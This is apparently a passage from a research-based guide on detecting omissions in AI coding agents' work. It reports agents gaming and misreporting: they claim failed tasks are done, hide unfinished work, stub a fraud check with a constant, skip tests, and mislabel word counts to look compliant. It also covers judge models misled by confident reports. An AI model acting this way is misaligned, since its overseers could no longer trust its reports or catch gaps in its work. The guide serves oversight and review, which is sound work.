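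LEDGER is a promising way to organize a review, but there is no evidence yet that it catches false claims. Kim and colleagues report no detection rates and did not test whether reviewers find more problems with the graph than without it. The links are a model's interpretation and can be wrong or incomplete, so a missing link may mean that the agent skipped a check or that the tool failed to connect it. The original records stay available for this reason.

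### Requirements the report never mentions

If the refund agent had listed only the five features it built, FaithDetector would have had no false claim to find, and LEDGER would have had no claim about the audit log to trace. Finding the missing log requires a separate check that starts from the request.

Using a claim checker to train agents could make them omit more. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims favours omission, because an agent can avoid an error by leaving the subject out. They suggest also comparing an accurate report with one that hedges too much, and scoring the accurate one higher.

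Fox and colleagues' trials on medical notes show how a separate check might work. The researchers suggest that models do badly when asked whether anything is missing because the question gives them nothing specific to look for. The alternative is to list the facts in the consultation first, then ask for each fact whether the note contains it. The table compares this method with their best simpler judge that kept false alarms below 10%.

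| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score for the note, averaged over eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps to list the facts and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that tells the model to list the facts, then check them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Listing the facts was clearly helpful, but even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. The researchers settled the cut-offs for the last two methods after the main run, so those methods' results may be somewhat optimistic. With the single prompt, the model could barely tell a note with an omission from its complete version when it had to answer without reasoning first.

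Neither method could reliably detect an omission when the note mentioned the same fact elsewhere. The missing fraud check may be similarly hard to detect, since the stub's name suggests that the check exists. But a developer with a written list of requirements has an advantage over the medical judges, which had to extract the facts from a conversation.

### AbsenceBench

Models may also miss omissions even when they can compare the incomplete version with the complete original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and pull request diffs. They showed 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers by F1, which is high only if a model names most of the missing lines and few others.

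Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2%. Results depended heavily on the material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96.0% on number sequences but only 40.0% on pull requests, still the best result in that category. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tried scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on pull requests.

The suggested explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which language models relate one part of a text to another. Roughly, each piece of text has a key, and the model uses the pieces whose keys match what is relevant at the current step. The model can attend to an inserted line through its keys, but a removed line has no keys in the edited version, so there is nothing at the gap to attend to.

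To test this, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning mode, improved from 35.7% to 64.9% on pull requests, and the other two models also improved. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker at every gap would make the task easier for any reader. In a real review, nobody can add such markers without already knowing what is missing.

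It is unclear how well 2026 models do on AbsenceBench. The benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still has 2025 models in its top places. Wizwand's results page, *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists a May 2026 entry in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote code to do the task, scoring 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers but 44.7% on pull requests. An ordinary program can compare two texts line by line, so the first two scores are weak evidence that models have become better at noticing gaps themselves.

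*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on a related task, reviewing lists of acceptable answers, some with a wrong entry and some with entries missing. Small models caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones, whereas a frontier model caught them only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as often. The study attributes the smaller gap to the frontier model's greater willingness to add entries, not to a better ability to find the missing ones.

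A coding agent can find deleted lines by running a comparison tool. The refund task is harder because there is no complete version of the code to compare with. Similarly, Fu and colleagues say that a model that solved their benchmark, which tests only the removal of text, could still fail to notice a missing reasoning step or piece of evidence.

### Asking the agent directly

An agent may already know what it left out, since Greenblatt's agents usually admitted gaps at once when asked whether they had finished. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the task was done, even though the script's errors showed that it had failed. When Greenblatt noticed that the machines weren't working and asked about it, the agent turned out to know about the failure.

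The wording of the question affects whether an agent discloses unfinished work. The agent that was supposed to convert a code base to asynchronous operation didn't mention the unfinished parts when Greenblatt asked how things worked, but admitted the problem when asked whether it had actually carried out the conversion. Greenblatt then told it to finish, and it again left part of the work undone without saying so. It finished only after several more reminders.

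These are again one user's observations, but they fit the controlled study by Xu and colleagues, in which agents could answer most of the questions their reports had left open. However, an agent can't report an omission it hasn't noticed. In the session about "task 211", the developer asked for an item-by-item check and the agent gave a false assurance. Agents also judge finished code poorly, with only 53% of their verdicts correct in BOBA-Bench.

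The agent's incentives may matter too. Greenblatt found that an agent has a reason to lie if it must declare its work complete before it can stop, but it has less to gain from a false answer when it is questioned after stopping.

### Training a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method meant to remove a model's incentive to hide its failures. After giving its normal answer, the model is asked for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model must list every explicit and implicit instruction, state whether the answer satisfied each one, and mention anything it was unsure about. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty and completeness, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer.

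OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. A model keeps any reward it got by cheating on the task and earns another for admitting it. This avoids the problem in the expected-loss model, where an agent that disclosed an omission always lost more than one that hid it.

In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words, and similar labels after others, which made the letter look correct. In its confession, it marked the word counts as an instruction it had not followed.

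OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all responses, not just those that broke an instruction. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess in more than a fifth of those.

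In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the model's main answer and its confession. The model learned to exploit the grader in the main answer, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI argues that this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that satisfies the grader. The result is encouraging because graders of real work also have weaknesses.

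Confessions are better suited to catching silent omissions than claim checking is, because they start from the instructions. The refund agent would have to list the audit log even if its report never mentioned it. However, most missed confessions came from confusion, for example when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't recognized its mistake. An agent that overlooked the audit log while working could overlook it again while confessing. The experiments were also small, and OpenAI presents them as a proof of concept.

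### A second model as reviewer

An agent's account of its work can persuade a fresh reviewer model, even though the reviewer did none of that work. Greenblatt found that reviewer models gave a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases. In harder ones, they sometimes accepted excuses for unfinished work or write-ups that greatly overstated what the agent had achieved. When the working agent started the reviewer itself, its instructions sometimes made the review less critical.

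Reviewers did better when Greenblatt told them what kind of cheating to look for, though some still missed it. FaithDetector's advantage over the plain request and the success of listing medical facts before checking them also suggest that it helps to specify what to check.

Advani measured how easily confident language misleads reviewers. Five models judged simulated customer-service sessions. Each judge's score was the chance that it would find a false success more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.58 with the whole session and 0.64 without the agent's closing message. A checklist didn't help, and the full task specification brought the score only to 0.63. All the judges tended to find honest admissions of failure more suspicious than false claims of success.

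A simple statistical program that analyzed the agents' wording scored about 0.83 on new tasks. If people could review only a tenth of the sessions, the program would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the sessions it selected would be false alarms. It also did much worse when trained on airline sessions and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may be harder to mislead.

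Reviewers can also report faults in correct work. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only the customer's goal and the agent's final answer had a false-alarm rate of 33%, even though it had been told that being unable to verify something was not evidence of a fault. A reviewer that can check the action record can still be swayed by suggestion. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), researchers falsely told a judge that an expert had confirmed the agent's failure. The judge had established that the work was correct, but it then invented a problem with the location of the files to agree with the expert.

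Some results can be checked without a model. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs written to read the software's final state matched human judgments on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judging from screenshots and the agent's actions matched them on 95. Someone has to write such a program for each requirement, but it can check directly for a new entry in the audit log, and a confident report from the agent doesn't affect its result.

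## Review routines that start from the request

A developer who checks an agent's work by hand can also start from the request and look for evidence that the agent met each requirement. The routine below combines methods that researchers have mostly studied separately. None of the studies tested the whole routine, and some steps have much better support than others.

| Step | Omissions it catches | Omissions it misses | Support |
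|---|---|---|---|
| Number the requirements before opening the work | Dropped requirements | Anything the request never stated | Laboratory and inspection experiments on related tasks |
| Find evidence for each requirement | Dropped requirements, and stubs if the evidence is behaviour | Missing conditions that the evidence doesn't exercise | Experiments on related tasks and a field study |
| In a bulk task, fix the total and reconcile item by item | Skipped items | Items the agent opened but hardly read | Trials of agents, without human reviewers |
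| Read test changes separately | Deleted, skipped and loosened tests | Special cases in the product's own code | An experiment with reviewers |
| Search for stubs, constants and sample data | Stubs, mocks and invented data | Code that doesn't exist, and well-disguised stubs | A study of public commits, without reviewers |
| Use the result as its user would | Missing features and unconnected code | Gaps that only unusual cases reveal | An experiment comparing testing methods |
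| Ask the agent what it did not do | Gaps the agent knows about | Gaps the agent overlooked | One practitioner's reports and a controlled study of agents |

People tend to take their criteria from whatever description they read, so the developer should write the list before reading the agent's report and put the question to the agent last.

### The refund task, requirement by requirement

Suppose the developer at the online shop copies the eight requirements into a table before opening the pull request. Next to each one, the developer writes what would show that the agent had met it, preferably something the service does. For requirement 6, the developer first needs an example of a suspicious refund, and chooses a refund for an order paid for with a stolen card.

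| No. | Requirement | Evidence sought | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund from the admin page | Refund a test order from the page | The refund goes through | Met |
| 2 | Full or partial refund | Refund one $50 order in full and $20 of another | Both amounts are right | Met |
| 3 | Never more than the customer paid | Try two separate $30 refunds on a $50 order | The service refuses the second | Met |
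| 4 | Only staff with permission | Try a refund from an account without permission | The service refuses it | Met |
| 5 | Email to the customer | Open the test customer's inbox | The email is there | Met |
| 6 | Fraud check before money moves | Refund the order paid for with the stolen card | The money goes out | Not met: the check is a stub |
| 7 | Audit log of who, what and when | Find the entries for the refunds above | There is no log | Not met |
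| 8 | Whole test suite passes | Compare the tests that ran with the full list, then run any skipped ones | The test for repeated requests fails | Not met: the agent skipped it |

A developer who only looked for matching code would find a function called `fraud_check` and might tick off requirement 6. Deciding beforehand what evidence would show that a requirement is met makes this less likely. It also helps to allow a fourth verdict besides "met", "partly met" and "not met". The developer can mark requirements they couldn't test as "not shown" and should treat them as open.

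### Linking requirements to the work

In software engineering, traceability means recorded links between requirements and the code that fulfils them. Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, had 71 people work out changes to two existing programs, with such links available for half of the tasks. Participants sketched their solutions on paper, to make the results depend less on programming skill. With the links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. An earlier paper, with 52 participants, reported figures of 21% and 60%, though the two probably share much of their data.

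*The Supportive Effect of Traceability Links in Architecture-Level Software Understanding* (Javed and Zdun, 2014) reports two more controlled experiments, on how well people understood a system's architecture. Participants who had traceability links gave significantly more correct answers, and their level of experience made no significant difference.

These experiments tested whether links help people find and understand existing code. Participants did not have to notice that a requirement had no code. The experiments support the second step only indirectly, by suggesting that a reviewer who knows which code belongs to which requirement will understand the change better. If the agent supplies the links, it could link requirement 6 to the stub.

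*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), a field study at Meta, describes a tool that checks an agent's code change against the developer's goals. The tool infers these goals from the developer's conversation with the agent and related documents, without looking at the code. Separately, a model describes what the change does. Another model compares that description with the goals and marks each goal as fully met, partly met or unmet. It also gives the change a drift score from 0 to 100, which rises with unmet goals and with risky changes that nobody requested.

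The researchers compared earlier and later versions of 193 changes. The score fell by 5.76 points more among authors who had seen the analysis than among those who hadn't. The effect was small, and its significance depended on the statistical test (p = 0.026 in a one-sided test, 0.063 in another). Authors chose whether to use the interface that showed the analysis, and more careful authors may have been more likely to use it. The score combines missing work with unrequested work, so the fall doesn't show how many omissions the authors repaired.

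The tool was good at recognizing changes that fully matched the request and changes that missed it almost entirely. But it put only about 35% of changes with moderate or significant drift in the right category, although most of its errors were off by one category. The refund change, with five of eight requirements met, would fall in this middle range. The verdict on each goal is therefore more useful to a reviewer than the overall score. The tool also failed to infer about 12% of the developers' goals, so a person should check any list of requirements that a model extracts from a long conversation.

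### Reconciling a bulk task

In a bulk task, the full list of items has to come from a source other than the agent's output. For the review of 500 past refunds, the developer can export the refund numbers from the shop's database and ask the agent for one row per refund, including those that look fine. A short program can then list every number that is missing from the agent's table or appears twice. Asking the agent to report what it covered isn't enough. Smyth and colleagues did this in every prompt, and in most of the incomplete reviews the agent still hid the gap.

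A complete table can still contain refunds that the agent never read. To check, the developer can pick some rows at random and look for each refund in the action record. If the agent skipped 200 of the 500, the chance that ten random rows include none of them is about 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. But if it skipped only 25, ten rows will miss the problem about 60% of the time, and the developer would have to check almost 60 rows for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A small sample will therefore usually reveal large-scale skipping, but it is a poor way to confirm that a review is complete. If the action record is available, a program can check every item instead.

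### Reading tests and searching for stand-ins

*Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) examined whether reviewers should read the tests before or after the production code. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), those who read the tests first found more defects in the test code and the same proportion in the production code. The experiment did not study tampering by agents, but it suggests that reviewers can look closely at tests without missing more defects in the production code.

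These commands show the refund branch's test changes on their own, then search all its added lines for telltale words and for functions that return a constant:

```
git diff main...HEAD -- tests/
git diff main...HEAD | grep -iE '^\+.*(skip|mock|stub|fake|todo|sample)'
git diff main...HEAD | grep -E '^\+ +return ("[^"]*"|True|False|None|[0-9]+)$'
```

The word search finds the skipped test, and the search for constants finds `return "safe"`. The developer can also search the production code for values that appear in the tests, such as a particular order number, to find special cases written only to pass them. Each match is only a reason to look more closely. Hora and Robbes, for example, counted the mocks in agents' commits but left to later research whether those mocks could have been avoided.

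Simple searches miss subtler stand-ins. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compared tests that agents wrote using mocks with reference versions. In one case, the reference mock returned a realistic series of numbers with some values missing, while the agent's returned a series of ones, which contains no suspicious word to search for. Searching the added lines can't find missing assertions either, and these alone made up more than 44% of the agents' failures in both Java and Python. The reviewer has to read each new test and ask what would make it fail.

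### Checklists and explicit strategies

A list of requirements is a kind of checklist, and the evidence that checklists improve code review is weak. In an experiment at an outsourcing company in India, 70 developers reviewed three changes to the text editor jEdit, and 67 of them produced usable results. The changes contained 3, 9 and 10 defects. One group worked without guidance. Another had an 18-item checklist beside the code, with at least one item relevant to each defect. The third had a guided version that presented the same questions one class or method at a time.

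All three groups did badly, with developers finding an average of 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in one large change and 2.4% in the other. The researchers found no strong overall relationship between guidance and performance. The plain checklist seemed to help with the hardest change, where its users found more defects per minute than the unguided group. The guided version appeared to help with the small change, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as stress and review time. Developers using the guided version also took about half an hour longer on average.

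The experiment wasn't a very good test of checklists. Most participants had little experience of code review, and more than half had already worked over eight hours that day. On the large changes, they answered fewer than half of the comprehension questions correctly, and a checklist question about a method is little use to a reviewer who doesn't understand the method. But *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) also found no significant benefit from a security checklist once reviewers knew to focus on security, and the inspection experiments with scenarios gave mixed results.

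A requirements list differs from these checklists because each item names something the work must contain. The refund developer only has to check for a log entry with a name and a time, rather than decide whether "all error cases" are present. This is a reason to expect the list to help more with omissions, but that is a guess until someone compares reviewers with and without it.

Reviewers who work from a list can also miss requirements that aren't on it. If the shop needs refunds to appear in its monthly sales figures but nobody wrote this down, all eight verdicts could be "met" even though the figures are wrong. People in the fault-tree experiment underestimated the causes missing from their list, which suggests that a final row for "anything else" won't help much. However, *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which a comment pointing out one bug did not make reviewers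 overlook other types of bug, although one comment is a much weaker influence than a full list.

Some rules are also impossible to infer from the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five Python functions and had AI models review them. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how hard it was to infer the business rule from the code. The exact rates are imprecise with so few functions, but human reviewers plausibly have the same difficulty. The developer could ask someone from accounting to read the list before work starts and, after the review, spend some time using the feature without looking at the list.

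### When the agent fills in the checklist

If the agent fills in the table, it can tick boxes falsely, as in the "task 211" session that Tang and colleagues describe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises treating an agent's account of its own work as a claim that still needs verification. Developers surveyed in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) seem to agree. One wanted a person to be accountable for establishing what testing the AI had done, with screenshots as proof.

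The agent can still suggest where to look. If it wrote "requirement 7: see `audit.py`, line 40" and that file didn't exist, the developer would find out in seconds. Behaviour is harder to fake if the developer runs the check, or if the project's automated system runs it with tests the agent can't edit.

Asking for a list of what was not done works best with specific questions. *The Verification Horizon* contains a scoring guide for omissions that suggests some topics, including whether all the files and instructions are present and whether the assistant made the checks the user asked for. For the refund task, the developer could ask:

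- Which requirements have no code, or only a placeholder?
- Which tests did you skip, change or delete, and why?
- Which data or results did you make up?
- What have you not run in its finished form?

Yang and colleagues propose a similar standard for work reports. A claim should identify the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. For example, the agent that tested its plugin only against a mock could have added that it had not yet checked start-up in the real program. The researchers haven't yet tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

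An honest list of omissions can save a lot of work, but a blank one proves very little.

### Planting gaps to measure the reviewer

A developer who has found three gaps doesn't know whether there were three or ten. Defect seeding is a way to estimate this. Someone plants a known number of defects, and the share that the reviewer finds serves as an estimate of the share of real defects found. The estimated number of real defects is then:

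real defects found × defects planted ÷ planted defects found

Suppose a colleague plants five gaps in a large change, and the reviewer finds three of them along with six real ones. The reviewer found 60% of the planted gaps. If the reviewer caught the same share of the real ones, the change has an estimated 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 real gaps, of which about 4 remain. In an example from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a team that finds 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones should expect 300 real faults, which leaves 81 to find.

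With only five planted gaps, the estimate depends heavily on luck. It would have been 15 real gaps if the reviewer had found two of the planted ones, and 7.5 if the reviewer had found four. The developer can conclude only that some gaps probably remain.

The method also assumes that planted and real gaps are equally easy to find. If the reviewer finds 60% of the planted gaps but only 30% of the real ones, the six real gaps found are out of 20, and 14 remain instead of 4. This error is likely if the colleague removes whole features while the agent leaves out conditions.

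*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested these assumptions on 17 programs that different programmers had written for the same task. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran before failing. Planted and natural errors were roughly comparable overall, as both ranged from easy to very hard to find. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one. Because the experiment detected errors by running the programs, it doesn't establish that a person reading the code would find both kinds equally easily.

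The colleague should remove the email code before creating the diff, because deleting it in a new commit may show the reviewer the deleted lines. It also helps to check that each planted gap is fair. Smyth and colleagues made sure that a model could find each planted defect when given only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. The exercise should be done on a separate copy of the code, so that nobody merges a planted gap by accident.

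Planting gaps to test a reviewer is roughly like mutation testing, which introduces faults into code to see whether a test suite catches them. Reviewers who expect planted gaps will probably look harder than usual, which makes the estimate of their normal performance too high. Planting is unnecessary if two reviewers work independently and compare lists. If one finds six gaps, the other finds five, and three are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10 gaps. This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same hard-to-notice gaps, as may well be true of omissions.

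### When time is short

This routine takes longer for larger tasks. Checking eight requirements might take an hour, but checking 80 could take more than a day, which would cancel much of the benefit of delegating the task. Smaller tasks help somewhat. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* cites research showing that reviewers perform significantly better on small changes. Splitting the refund feature into two pull requests may make each requirement easier to check, although the number of requirements stays the same.

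When reviewers can't check everything, Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on the claims that determine what people accept, merge, deploy or build on. In one of their cases, an agent's health check succeeded, but on an older version of the software than the one in question. Before deploying software, a reviewer should therefore confirm that the evidence is about the version being deployed.

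The developer can also ask who would notice if a requirement were missing. If the refund email never arrived, customers would complain within days, but nobody would complain about a missing audit log or fraud check. The developer can start with requirements whose absence would be harmful but go unnoticed, and leave the email until last. Agents may also be more likely to skip these requirements, if Greenblatt is right that they tend to drop parts that are hard to check.

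Software that ranks the riskiest parts of a diff can't make this choice for the developer. Maddila and colleagues tested such a tool at Meta. At least one of its top five findings pointed to the location of a real defect in 9.8% of the problematic changes, compared with 3.0% for the company's existing AI reviewer. The researchers excluded problems that a reviewer couldn't identify from the diff alone, so the results are little evidence of how well the tool finds missing requirements.

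In ten minutes, the developer could run the searches, try one suspicious refund, look for its log entry and send the same request twice. These checks would expose all three omissions in the refund task. They are easy to choose for someone who already knows where the gaps are, but a developer who didn't know might spend the ten minutes on the admin page.
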